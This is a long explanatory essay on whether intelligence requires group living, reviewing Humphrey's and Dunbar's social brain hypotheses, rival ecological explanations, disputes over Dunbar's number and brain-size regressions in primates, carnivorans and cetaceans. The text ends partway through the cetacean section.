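# Social life and the evolution of intelligence: must an intelligent mind come from a group-living species, and would a solitary one be less dominant?

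## The social intelligence hypothesis and its rivals

The social intelligence hypothesis holds that the demands of living with others of one's species, such as keeping allies and outwitting competitors, selected for greater cognitive ability, above all in monkeys, apes and humans. Psychologists and primatologists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s as an alternative to the older view that intelligence evolved for finding food, escaping predators and making tools. It is now a leading explanation of large brains, though biologists still argue about how much it explains. Some writers also conclude from the same biology that the desire to dominate others is a product of group life.

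The social intelligence hypothesis tries to explain why large brains evolved even though they use so much energy. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but consumes about 20% of the energy a person takes in, as the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar pointed out in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* in 1998. The brain needs this energy even during starvation, and interruptions generally do lasting harm to its development, as van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. Natural selection should therefore reduce any brain tissue whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. Yet for their body size, birds and mammals have brains about ten times larger than those of fishes, amphibians and reptiles, with wide variation inside each group. The larger brains must have brought some benefit that made up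 for the extra energy they used.

### How the social answer arose

Until the 1980s most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved because it helped animals deal with the physical world, and regarded complex societies as a by-product of technical intelligence. Richard Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, traces the opposing view to Michael Chance and Allan Mead, who in 1953 were struck by the manoeuvring of male baboons and suggested that such challenges might select for intelligence. The lemurs Alison Jolly studied led highly social lives but seemed inept with objects, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that society is a product of intelligence. In 1966 she proposed that intelligence might instead result from the complexity of social living.

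The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made the fullest case ten years later, in *The social function of intellect* (1976). Apes solved difficult reasoning problems in the laboratory, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains of central Africa had plenty of food, few predators and little to do. Even termite fishing, in which chimpanzees push a probe into a termite mound, seemed to require practice and imitation more than reasoning. A researcher who tried it could not work out in advance which probe would work, and learned best by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Since selection does not maintain unused abilities, Humphrey concluded that the apes' intelligence had some other use.

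Humphrey argued that apes need intelligence to deal with their companions. Apes that depend on learned techniques need a long childhood and elders to learn from, so they need to live in a community of mixed ages. Its members squabble over food and mates, but they also lose if the community breaks up. Each has to anticipate how the others will react while the others do the same, which Humphrey compared to chess. Because the opponents belong to the same breeding population, any inherited gain in social skill spreads, and the next generation faces cleverer opponents. He called this a ratchet and expected it to stop only when settling social arguments took up too much time.

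The weakest step in the argument is the premise that foraging is easy. In *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) report fieldwork suggesting that grey-cheeked mangabeys, an African monkey, decide whether to return to a tree by combining their memory of how ripe its fruit was with the weather since then. Humphrey himself left the question open. In a postscript he complained that there were no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence, and he named two animals that may not fit the hypothesis, wolves, which are perhaps more social than clever, and orangutans, which are perhaps more clever than social.

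### Tactics, bonds and lessons

Byrne and his colleague Andrew Whiten gave the idea its best-known label in 1988 with *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a collection of papers that emphasized tactics. For example, a young monkey that sees an adult at a good feeding spot may scream so that its higher-ranking mother runs over and drives the adult away, leaving the food to the youngster. The label is a little misleading, because the hypothesis covers friendship, alliances and making up after fights as much as deception, provided that they ultimately benefit the animal or its kin.

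The Machiavellian hypothesis also has weaker and stronger versions. In *Social learning, culture and the ‘socio-cultural brain’ of human and non-human primates*, Whiten and van de Waal start with the modest claim that primates use their intelligence on one another. A more ambitious claim is that social life shaped intelligence more than foraging and predators did. The boldest is that social life produced abilities suited specifically to social problems, such as working out what another animal knows or wants. Fieldwork has amply confirmed the modest claim, but the other two are much harder to test.

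Dunbar's version, the social brain hypothesis, dates from 1992 and emphasizes the number of relationships rather than tactics. An animal in a stable group has to keep track of its own relationships and those between its companions, and their number grows faster than the group does: 5 animals form 10 possible pairs, and 50 form 1,225. Dunbar proposed that the capacity of the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain associated with reasoning, limits the size of the group a species can maintain. Later comparisons of birds and non-primate mammals linked large brains to lasting pairs rather than large groups, and Dunbar and others shifted their emphasis from the number of relationships to their closeness.

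Great apes have very large brains, yet not all of them live in recognisably complex groups, which is hard to explain if social politics or group size drove the evolution of intelligence. The more recent cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that company matters because animals can pick up knowledge and skills from it. Later researchers built this idea into a mathematical model, the cultural brain hypothesis. Whiten and van de Waal call the cultural version partly a branch of the Machiavellian hypothesis and partly a competitor. It also blurs the line between social and technical intelligence. Byrne asks, for example, whether learning a feeding skill by watching a companion is a social aptitude or a physical one.

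Whether a species supports the social intelligence hypothesis can depend on the measure of social complexity. Crows and parrots mostly form long-term pairs and do not live in particularly large groups, so their intelligence is hard to explain if the measure is group size but fits the hypothesis if it is the closeness of bonds.

### The rival explanations

Ecological hypotheses are based on the older idea that the demands of the habitat selected for intelligence. Dunbar distinguishes three. Fruit-eaters may need better memories than leaf-eaters, because fruit is patchy and short-lived; animals with large ranges may need larger mental maps; and animals that extract hidden food, such as termites or gum, may need more skill. Spider monkeys, which live on fruit, do have larger brains for their size than howler monkeys, which eat leaves. Dunbar objects that special foraging problems may explain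 particular species, but not why primates in general, including ordinary leaf-eaters, have larger brains than other mammals.

Timing may also favor the social hypothesis over the extractive foraging hypothesis. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022), stable foraging groups appeared when primates shifted from night to day activity, whereas tool use and extractive foraging occur in only a few lineages, most of them fairly recent. If so, group living came before both. The argument is weaker against the fruit hypothesis, since remembering where fruit ripens requires no tools.

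The cognitive buffer hypothesis links intelligence to environmental change more than to any particular food. Where seasons are harsh or supplies unpredictable, an animal that can learn and improvise should survive conditions that kill others. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* reports the expected association between variable environments and large brains across some 1,200 bird species. Environmental variation explained only 4% of the variation in brain size overall, but 44% among owls. A large brain is not the only way to cope. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019) notes that grouse live all year in variable habitats without relatively large brains.

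The expensive brain hypothesis holds that a lineage can enlarge its brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less for something else, such as digestion, growth or reproduction. Van Schaik and colleagues present it as a complement to hypotheses about the benefits of large brains. It helps to explain why social carnivores and monkeys, which face similar cognitive demands, differ in brain size. It also offers another possible explanation for the large brains of fruit-eaters. Fruit is harder to find than leaves but richer in energy, and the brains may reflect the extra energy as much as the harder search.

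Diet and brain size can also reinforce each other, since better food supports a larger brain, which helps the animal find better food. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, regard the division between social and ecological intelligence as artificial, because problems in the wild mix the two. This is a good reason not to treat the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but it leaves open whether any lineage could have become intelligent without social problems to solve.

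### Driver, sufficient cause, necessary condition

Three claims in this debate are easy to confuse. The first is the historical claim that social life drove intelligence in a particular lineage, as in Humphrey's account of the apes. The second, a far larger claim, is that social life is sufficient for intelligence, so any lineage living in complex, lasting groups, including wolves, would become highly intelligent. The third is that social life is necessary, so a lineage without it, such as that of the octopus, could never become highly intelligent.

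A clever solitary animal refutes only the claim that social life is necessary for intelligence. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains for their body size among invertebrates, and that most of them live largely alone. If their behaviour is as intelligent as it looks, intelligence can evolve by at least one route other than social life. Social life could still have driven the evolution of intelligence in the ancestors of chimpanzees. Solitary species also don't test the claim that social life is sufficient for intelligence, because refuting that claim would require an animal with a rich social life and modest intelligence.

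Positive evidence has similar limits. Basava and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition, both between and within species. This supports the view that social life matters in many lineages. But an average tendency allows for exceptions, so it cannot show that social life is necessary for intelligence. The great majority of the pooled studies also dealt with primates, other mammals and birds.

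### Who counts as solitary, and what counts as clever

A species is a sound counterexample to the hypothesis only if its social life has been described correctly. Adults usually range in a group in group-living species, as a pair in pair-living species, and alone in solitary species, though a solitary animal may still know its neighbours and meet them. Many nocturnal prosimians, the primate group that includes lemurs and bushbabies, at first looked like an exception to Dunbar's pattern because he gave them a group size of one, based on field reports that called them semi-solitary. They fitted the pattern once later studies counted the animals that shared a nest by day. Group size can also overstate how social a species is. A winter flock of finches around a grain store is large, but it is temporary and lacks the lasting relationships between known individuals that the hypothesis requires.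 An animal that lives alone today may also have had sociable ancestors. Comparisons of living species have to infer past environments from present ones, a drawback that *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* stresses.

Intelligence is even harder to compare across species, so researchers have often measured brains. Large animals have large brains partly because large bodies need more brain tissue to run them. *Relative brain size* removes this effect. Researchers plot brain size against body size on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line, log(brain) = a + b × log(body), and record how far each species lies above or below it. If the line predicts a brain of 100 grams and the real one weighs 120, the ratio is 1.2, which biologists call the encephalization quotient. Byrne argues that this ratio is a better measure of the demand a brain places on the body than of what the brain can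 do. Computing power depends on the number of components, and two species with the same quotient but different body sizes can differ hugely in spare neurons. Body size is also an unreliable baseline because in primates it tends to change before brain size does, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). A lineage that has recently grown bigger may therefore look small-brained for a while.

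Dunbar preferred the *neocortex ratio*, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The neocortex fills 50% to 80% of a primate's brain, which gives ratios from 1 to 4. One of his reasons was that it predicted group size best of the nine measures he compared. This is a problem in a test of whether brain size and group size are related, because choosing the measure that best predicts group size tends to favor finding a relationship. Cognitive studies of primates provide independent support for the measure, since the neocortex ratio and absolute brain size predict performance better than relative brain size does.

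To relate such measures to social life, researchers use regression, which fits the line that best predicts one quantity from another. Because related species resemble each other, a plain regression can count the same evolutionary event several times. If five baboon species inherited large brains and large groups from one ancestor, for example, it counts one event as five. A *phylogenetic regression* uses the family tree to correct for this. One common method compares lineages that split from a common ancestor, testing whether the one that came to live in larger groups also evolved a larger neocortex. Even a corrected correlation does not show that group living caused larger brains, because larger brains might have made larger groups possible, or richer food might have allowed both.

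Even if measured perfectly, brain size would be an imperfect measure of intelligence, because much of the brain serves the senses and movement. Leadbeater and Thornton highlight the puzzle that fishes manage some cognitive feats similar to those of birds and mammals, although fish brains are about a tenth the size relative to their bodies. Still, van Schaik and colleagues report a modest but robust tendency for individuals with larger brains to do better on intelligence tests within humans and within chimpanzees, where senses and bodies vary little. Brain size is more reliable for identifying a trend across many species than for judging one, which is a serious limitation when the case for or against the necessity of group living may rest on a handful of unusual animals.

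Whether intelligence can arise without social life matters for claims about dominance. Some argue, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, that an intelligent mind without social ancestry would lack the desire to dominate. This argument assumes that such a mind is possible.

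## Brain size and group size in primates

The social brain hypothesis predicts that primates with a larger neocortex live in larger groups. Dunbar tested this in 1992 on 36 genera of monkeys, apes and prosimians, using brain volumes that the anatomist Heinz Stephan and his colleagues had published in 1981. The neocortex ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in mean group size between genera, while the share of fruit in the diet was unrelated to the neocortex ratio. Later researchers added more species, corrected for shared ancestry and analysed diet and group size together, and some but not all of them still found the relationship between neocortex and group size.

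### Dunbar's equation

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the relationship as

log(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log(CR),

where N is the mean group size of a genus, CR is its neocortex ratio and the logarithms are to base 10. Without the logarithms this becomes N = 1.24 × CR^3.389, which rises steeply. A genus with a neocortex ratio of 2 should live in groups of about 13, and a genus with a ratio of 3 in groups of about 51.

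A group in this sense consists of the animals with which an individual maintains personal relationships, even if they are not all in the same place. Chimpanzees, for example, belong to a lasting community but spend their days in small parties whose membership keeps changing, so Dunbar counts the community. He uses average group size because a primate group that grows too large splits in two. The largest groups on record are therefore probably close to splitting, and their size is a poor measure of how large a group the animals can maintain.

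The equation predicts group size from brain size, although the hypothesis holds that the need for larger groups came first. Dunbar explains this by separating two timescales. Over evolutionary time, the habitat determines how large a group a species needs, and this need selects for a larger neocortex. Within an animal's lifetime, its inherited neocortex limits how many relationships it can maintain. In *Neocortex size and group size in primates* (1995), Dunbar used estimated neocortex sizes to predict group sizes for species outside the original sample, and the results agreed with the earlier ones.

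### The human prediction

The same equation is the source of "Dunbar's number", the claim that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships. The human brain has a volume of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, of which the neocortex takes up 1,006.5 and the rest 245.3, a ratio of 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying by 3.389 gives 2.077, and adding 0.093 gives 2.170, which is the logarithm of about 148.

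This is a long extrapolation, since the human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate. Dunbar's 95% confidence interval runs from 100 to 231, and using other measures of brain size, he predicted group sizes between 108 and 249. The curve is also steep, so an error of 10% in the human ratio would change the predicted group size by more than a third.

Dunbar compared the prediction with published accounts of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, which describe groups at three levels. Overnight camps held 30 to 50 people and tribes 500 to 2,500. Villages and clans fell in between, averaging 148 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. That average is strikingly close to the prediction, but Dunbar had not decided in advance which level the equation should predict. He looked for any human grouping of about the right size, and with three levels to choose from, he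 had a fair chance of finding one.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's calculation with more species and with methods that correct for shared ancestry. Their Bayesian models put the average human group between 69 and 109, with 95% intervals spanning 4 to 520. Generalized least squares put it between 16 and 42, with intervals spanning 2 to 336. The model they consider closest to Dunbar's original idea predicts 69, with an interval from 4 to 292. They conclude that this approach cannot establish a limit on human group size.

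In *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, Dunbar replies with data on actual human groups and networks. The average size across 24 samples was 154, with a range from 72 to 250, and personal networks averaged 149 members in a sample of 61 million people. He also objects to the use of ordinary regression, which assumes that the predictor, here brain size, is measured without error. The fitted line is too flat if that assumption is false, or if the species fall into several parallel bands, which Dunbar calls grades. In his own data, ordinary regression predicts a human group size of 82, a method that allows for error in both variables predicts 132, and a line through the apes and humans alone predicts 152.

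The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. By Dunbar's description, the band of apes and humans includes the human data point, so the line partly reproduces the value it is supposed to predict. His equation for the apes alone gives about 140, which is still close to 154 but relies on only four genera.

Dunbar also accuses Lindenfors and colleagues of using the wrong kind of interval. For his ordinary regression he calculates a narrow interval, 56 to 122, and a wide one, 26 to 246. He argues that only the narrow one matters, because the aim is to predict the human average and not the spread of human populations. But every point in the regression is already the average of a genus. The narrow interval shows where the fitted line probably lies, and the wide one shows how far a single genus may fall from it. Humans are a single genus, so the wide interval is the right one. (Statisticians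 call the wide one the prediction interval, while Dunbar uses the names the other way round.)

The primate equation therefore adds little support for the number 150, so evidence for it has to come from studies of human networks. The social brain hypothesis doesn't depend on that number, because a relationship across many species can be real and still be too loose to predict the value for one of them.

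### Diet or group size

A more serious challenge came from a study of the relationship between brain size and group size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien recounts starting from two earlier papers that contradicted each other. One reported the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both presented their result as support for the social brain hypothesis. If either pattern can count as support, researchers need to define social complexity more clearly before they can test the hypothesis on mating systems.

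Because the two papers had used different species, DeCasien, Williams and Higham assembled a much larger sample for *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). After controlling for body size and ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size, but none of several measures of sociality did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. This result is compatible with a social origin of intelligence if the reason is the energy in fruit rather than the difficulty of finding it, because a species might need larger brains for social life and richer food to fuel them.

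Later in 2017 Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, examined how much such results depend on the data. They combined the same brain measurements with each of two separate compilations of primate behaviour and ecology. Each compilation supplied five possible predictors: group size, home range size, diet, whether the species is active by day or night, and whether it lives on the ground or in trees.

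Home range was the most consistent predictor. It had a significant effect in both full datasets and appeared in all seven of the best-fitting models, whereas group size appeared in only two. But the results varied between datasets. Activity by day was significant in the first and narrowly missed significance in the second. When Powell and colleagues restricted both datasets to the same species, diet became the significant predictor in one and home range in the other. The brain data, species and statistical method were now identical, so the difference came entirely from how field researchers had recorded and classified behaviour.

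This is less surprising given how much group size can vary within a single species. Yellow baboon groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals within one study population, and estimates of group size across all baboons differ about twentyfold. A comparative study has to reduce this variation to one number per species. Body size alone also accounted for most of the variation in brain size, 77% in the first dataset and 73% in the second. Adding all five behavioural and ecological predictors raised these figures to only 80% and 75%.

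When Powell and colleagues used only the species in Stephan's collection, they found the older result again, with group size in the best model for both datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of species. Stephan's sample, which has supplied most of the evidence for the social hypothesis, may happen to favor it.

Larger samples have not always gone against the social hypothesis, though. *Why big brains?*, a later comparison of primates and carnivores, found that all of its best models for primates included diet, but it also found that whole-brain volume was linked to two measures of sociality.

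### How the choice of predictors changes the answer

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, examined a second source of instability, the researcher's choice of which variables to include in the model. They used data on 40 primate species and six common predictors: the number of females in the group, the number of males, the age at which females mature, lifespan, the rate of innovation and the percentage of fruit in the diet. They ran a model for each of the 63 possible combinations of predictors, once for whole-brain size and once for neocortex size, and included body weight in every model.

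Whether the number of females predicted whole-brain size depended on which other predictors were in the model, even though the species and brain sizes were the same. With all five other predictors included, the number of females was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.017. (The p-value is the probability of a relationship at least this strong arising by chance if no real relationship existed, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.) With only age at maturity and innovation included, the p-value was 0.540, which is no evidence of a relationship. Researchers could have published the first model as support for the social brain hypothesis or the second as evidence against it.

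A regression with several predictors estimates what each one adds when the others stay constant. Primates that eat fruit also tend to range widely, and species with many females tend to have many males. When predictors vary together like this, few cases in the data can separate their effects, and a small change in the model can change which predictor appears to matter.

However, the results were more stable for the neocortex than for the whole brain. The number of females was significant in only 4 of the 32 models of whole-brain size that included it, but in all 32 models of neocortex size. Fruit was significant in 26 of 32 whole-brain models and in none of the neocortex models. When Wartel and colleagues repeated the 2017 diet study with different brain data, including Stephan's, group size became significant and diet no longer was.

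Wartel and colleagues advise caution even about the neocortex result, because researchers have tested so many variables on the same few brains that some would look significant by chance. In their best model for the neocortex, a larger neocortex went with more females in the group but fewer males, although the effect of males just missed significance. If the number of relationships were what mattered, a larger neocortex should go with more males too.

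### The defenders' reply

Susanne Shultz and Dunbar argue that the contradictions largely disappear when different measures of brain size are considered separately. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, they collected 44 published analyses of primate brains and counted how many found a significant relationship with each kind of trait.

| Brain measure | Social traits | Cognition and behaviour | Ecology |
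|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Neocortex volume | 4 of 6 | 8 of 8 | not tested |
| Whole-brain volume | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 2 |
| Relative brain size | 7 of 15 | 3 of 9 | leaf-eating 6 of 7, home range 1 of 5 |

Studies of the neocortex ratio always found a link with social life, while studies of relative brain size found one less than half the time. Diet is linked mainly to relative brain size, and leaf-eaters have small brains for their bodies. Shultz and Dunbar conclude that the two groups of researchers have been answering different questions, one about how much energy a brain uses and the other about what it can do.

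They tested this with a path analysis, a method that fits several regressions and arranges the results as a network of arrows between the variables. In the best-fitting models, group size and the volume of the rest of the brain both predicted neocortex size. The volume of the rest of the brain was associated with a diet rich in fruit and a large home range. Wartel and colleagues had found much the same division between neocortex and whole brain. This agreement supports the explanation, although the two analyses shared some brain data.

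Many of the studies behind the 44 analyses reused the same brains, so six positive results for the neocortex ratio are not six separate confirmations. Journals may also have published fewer negative results. Many papers did not report how strong the relationships were, so Shultz and Dunbar had to combine p-values. They acknowledge all of these problems. Dunbar had also chosen the neocortex ratio partly because it predicted group size well, which favors that measure in the count.

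The same paper makes it harder to separate social from ecological intelligence. Shultz and Dunbar recorded which behaviours occur in 129 primate species and looked for traits that tend to appear together. Tool use, innovation and the extraction of hidden food formed one cluster with deception, coalitions, social learning and the policing of fights. Species that do more of one generally do more of the others, and they also live in larger groups. Shultz and Dunbar take this as evidence of a general ability used for both social and ecological problems. They argue that it first evolved for social life, because stable groups appeared earlier than tool use, but the cluster alone is equally consistent with the ability having first evolved for ecological problems.

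### Constraints and selection

Dunbar also objects that the studies favoring diet tested which factors constrain brain size, when they were meant to test which factors selected for it. A selection pressure is the benefit that makes a larger brain worth having, and a constraint is whatever a species must change to support one. Dunbar and Shultz extend this criticism to the field in *Four errors and a fallacy*, where they attribute most of the disputes to conceptual errors.

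The argument starts with a species that moves into a habitat with more predators and needs larger groups for protection. Larger groups require more social skill, which selects for a larger brain. The larger brain needs more energy, which selects for a better diet, such as one with more fruit. In this history, the need for company causes the increase in brain size, and the diet makes it possible. Now suppose that a researcher studies the living descendants and uses diet and group size as competing predictors of brain size. Diet will predict it well because an animal can only grow as much brain as its food supports, but group size will predict it poorly because the brain finishes growing long before the animal joins an adult group. According to Dunbar, the researcher should instead treat group size as the outcome and ask whether brain size limits it.

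The first half of this argument is sound. The benefit of a large brain is distinct from the diet that fuels it, so a strong correlation between brain size and fruit-eating does not rule out a social benefit. A regression that treats group size and diet as competing explanations can mislead, especially if diet changed in response to brain size.

The second half is much weaker. Dunbar says using group size to predict brain size would require causes to act backwards in time, because brains develop before animals join adult groups. This is true of an individual, but the data are averages for whole species. Over thousands of generations, the groups ancestors lived in can affect the brains of their descendants, which is the central idea of the social brain hypothesis.

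Swapping the outcome and the predictor does not help much either. If brain size and group size show no relationship once body size and diet are held constant, they will show none whichever is the outcome, as long as the species, the other variables and the correction for ancestry stay the same. Dunbar cites Wartel and colleagues as proof that the swap matters, but their main analysis always used the brain as the outcome and varied the list of predictors.

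Powell and colleagues accept that selection and constraint are different in principle but doubt that anyone can separate them with these data. They also note that if diet matters only because it provides energy, brain size should correlate more strongly with diet than with home range size, but they found no such pattern.

### Thirty-one pairs of species

In July 2026 Dunbar returned to the question with *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, which compared 31 pairs of living primate species. For each pair he calculated how much the two species' brains differ in size beyond what their difference in body size predicts, then checked whether the species also differ in other ways. Comparing pairs corrects for shared ancestry.

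Species with larger brains than expected tended to live in larger groups than the species they were paired with (a correlation of 0.61), eat more fruit (0.42) and spend more time on the ground. Dunbar uses time on the ground as a rough measure of danger from predators, because there are fewer places to escape to there. He infers that predators made larger groups necessary, that larger groups selected for larger brains, and that more fruit supplied the energy for those brains.

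The evidence for the last step is weak. Across all the pairs, fruit-eating did not differ reliably between those in which brain size had outpaced body size and those in which it had lagged behind. The difference became significant only when Dunbar left out the lemurs and their relatives, many of which eat insects. The analysis also omitted home range, the most consistent ecological predictor in the 2017 comparison.

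The larger problem is that the brain measurements are again those that Stephan published in 1981. Dunbar had good reasons for using them. He was re-examining a 1999 study that had relied on the same collection, and it provides brain and body weights from the same animals. Larger compilations often combine a brain size from one population with a body weight from another. They also estimate brain size from the volume of the skull, which overstates it by 5% to 10%. However, Powell and colleagues had also found an effect of group size in Stephan's species, and it faded when they added others. Dunbar used newer figures for group size, but a new analysis of the same species cannot show that the relationship holds in others. A convincing answer would need equally careful measurements from many more species.

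Dunbar's sorting of the pairs into five bands, or grades, also deserves caution. Without the bands, the time since two species separated accounts for about 20% of the variation in how far brain size has outpaced body size, compared with 89% when they are included. But he grouped the pairs by their distance from a sloping line. Points at a similar distance from a line will lie close to a line parallel to it, so much of the improvement follows from the method. One band contains only humans and chimpanzees.

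Dunbar then applies the same reasoning to human ancestors, comparing fossil species from about the last four million years with living chimpanzees. The australopithecines, the small-brained, upright-walking relatives of early humans, fit the pattern of other primates. From about 2.5 million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared, brain size rose steeply without a matching rise in body size. Dunbar links this to a move into open country, where larger groups would have offered protection, and to a richer diet that included scavenged meat from about 2 million years ago and hunted meat from about 600,000 years ago.

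The increase in brain size is well documented, but the social explanation for it is not. Fossils don't show group size, so researchers can only infer it from habitat and brain size. Open country, more meat and larger brains appeared at roughly the same time, which would also fit the view that finding and obtaining meat selected for intelligence.

### Two areas of the prefrontal cortex

Because the brain serves many purposes, some researchers now compare particular regions. Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging*, measured two areas at the front of the brain in 16 primate species, including humans. The first, the frontal pole, contributes to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which may also help in understanding other minds. The second, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, supports working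 memory. If social life had shaped one ability more than the other, the size of one area should be more closely related to social life than the size of the other.

Body mass, daily travel distance and population density together best explained the size of the frontal pole, the dorsolateral area and the whole brain. Bouret and colleagues treat daily travel as a measure of foraging demands and population density as a measure of social demands. The frontal pole was much more sensitive to density than the dorsolateral area. Density and travel had about equal weight for the frontal pole, while travel had somewhat more weight for the whole brain.

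These findings suggest that foraging and social life both matter, in different proportions for different abilities. But the sample included only 16 species, and when Bouret and colleagues left out each species in turn, the effect of density on the frontal pole lost significance in three cases. Frontal pole size was also almost perfectly correlated with whole-brain size, and once they held whole-brain size constant, neither density nor travel had a detectable effect. Population density is also an indirect measure of social life. Animals may be numerous in a forest because food is plentiful there, and plentiful food could support larger brains too.

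### What correlations can show about cause

Virtually all studies of why primate brains grew large rely on correlations, as Dunbar and Shultz stressed in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017). Correlations can still support a hypothesis. If a large neocortex evolved together with large groups in many separate lineages, chance and shared ancestry become poor explanations. Correlations can also count against a hypothesis. If group size is the right measure of social demands, and those demands drove the growth of primate brains in general, the relationship should not depend on which species are included.

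Correlations are much less useful for finding the direction of cause. Among the pairs in Dunbar's 2026 paper, brain size was related to both group size and body size, but group size and body size were unrelated once he controlled for brain size. He reads this as a chain in which larger groups selected for larger brains, and larger brains then selected for larger bodies. The same pattern would appear if larger bodies led to larger brains and then to larger groups, or if brains grew for some other reason and made both larger bodies and larger groups possible. Dunbar's statistical test favored the first chain, but it compares the strength of relationships among living species, and all three histories could produce the same relationships.

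Adding more variables does not solve the problem. Path analysis starts from assumptions about which variables may affect which, and Powell and colleagues point out that it cannot identify causes from correlations alone. It also cannot rule out the influence of an unmeasured variable.

Changes over time, such as fossils that show which trait appeared first, can give better evidence about the direction of causation. So can experiments, such as those in which researchers housed macaques in groups of different sizes and compared their brains. Across primates, the neocortex is the part of the brain most persistently linked with group size, but diet and ranging are linked more consistently than group size with the size of the whole brain. Social life therefore remains a likely cause of primate intelligence, but the evidence is not enough to rank it above foraging.

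Comparisons among primates are even less informative about whether intelligence requires group living. Primates have a larger share of species living in stable groups than any other order of mammals, so there are few primate lineages in which to study what happens to intelligence without such groups.

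## Brain size and social life in other animals

Other orders of mammals vary more in their social lives than primates do. In one sample, 74% of living primate species formed stable groups, compared with 25% of living carnivorans, the order that includes dogs, cats, bears and weasels (Shultz and Dunbar, 2010, *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals but is associated with sociality*). If social life generally selects for larger brains, social species in such orders should have larger brains for their body size than solitary ones.

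### Carnivorans

Early evidence from carnivorans linked social life to larger brains. Pérez-Barbería, Shultz and Dunbar (2007), in *Evidence for coevolution of sociality and relative brain size in three orders of mammals*, classified carnivorans, primates and hoofed mammals as social or nonsocial, and as large-brained or small-brained for their body size. Of the 38 social carnivorans, 28 had large brains (74%), compared with 17 of the 48 nonsocial ones (35%).

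To correct for shared ancestry, they fitted two models to the family tree of each order. In the first, brain size and sociality changed independently, while in the second, the chance of a change in one trait depended on the state of the other. The second model fitted the carnivorans clearly better than the first (p = 0.005), but the evidence for hoofed mammals was weaker. Still, 27 of the 86 carnivorans were exceptions, either nonsocial with a large brain or social with a small one.

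Two years later the biologists John Finarelli and John Flynn included fossils in a comparison of 289 land carnivorans, about half of them extinct, according to *Smart and social?* (2009), a summary from the American Museum of Natural History. The correlation between brain size and sociality disappeared when they left out the dog family, whose brains began to enlarge about 10 million years ago. Bears, small cats and weasels have large brains but don't live in groups, while meerkats are highly social and have small brains. A single lineage like the dog family can sometimes produce a significant result even after a correction for shared ancestry.

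Shultz and Dunbar's 2010 paper was partly a response to Finarelli and Flynn, who had compared how brain size scales with body size. Shultz and Dunbar objected that this does not necessarily show how brains changed over time. Using 511 living and fossil species from six orders of mammals, they estimated how fast relative brain size had increased in each order. The increase was faster in orders where more of the living species form stable groups, with a correlation of 0.92.

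That correlation rests on only six data points, and averages for whole orders cannot show which species within an order have large brains. Brains grew significantly in the suborder of carnivorans that contains dogs, but not in the one that contains cats. The dogs' suborder also includes bears and weasels, so its solitary members could account for much of the growth. The paper therefore does not refute the finding that the link depends on dogs.

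Later studies of carnivorans have mostly supported ecological explanations of brain size. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size in carnivorans* (Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen, 2022) tested 13 possible predictors on 124 species. Relative brain size was larger in species with large home ranges and smaller in species spread over a wide geographic area. Neither group size nor a score for social complexity appeared in the best model for the order or in the best model for the dog family, although the dog family analysis had only 23 species. Home range is an imperfect measure of ecology, since a pack needs more land than a lone animal. The best model for the whole order also explained only 12% of the variation in relative brain size.

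The strongest evidence for a social effect on carnivoran brains concerns the cerebrum, the part that includes the neocortex. Swanson, Holekamp and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*, scanned the skulls of 36 species and reconstructed the shape of the brain inside. They scored social complexity from group size, the size of hunting or feeding parties, and how closely the group kept together. The score did not predict the size of the whole brain, but more social species had a larger cerebrum relative to the rest of the brain. Species with one enlarged region also tended to have others that were smaller than expected, so a social effect on the cerebrum could go unnoticed in studies of whole brains. Results for primates similarly differ between the neocortex and the whole brain.

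### Whales and dolphins

Whales and dolphins have the largest brains of any animals, and many of them hunt together, form alliances and learn calls from one another. *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains* (Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz, 2017) compared brain size and group size in 46 species. Species in mid-sized groups had the largest brains, followed by those that gather in "mega-pods" of dozens to hundreds, and then by those that usually travel alone or in very small groups. A curve that rises and then falls fitted this pattern well, but there was no significant linear trend (p = 0.67).

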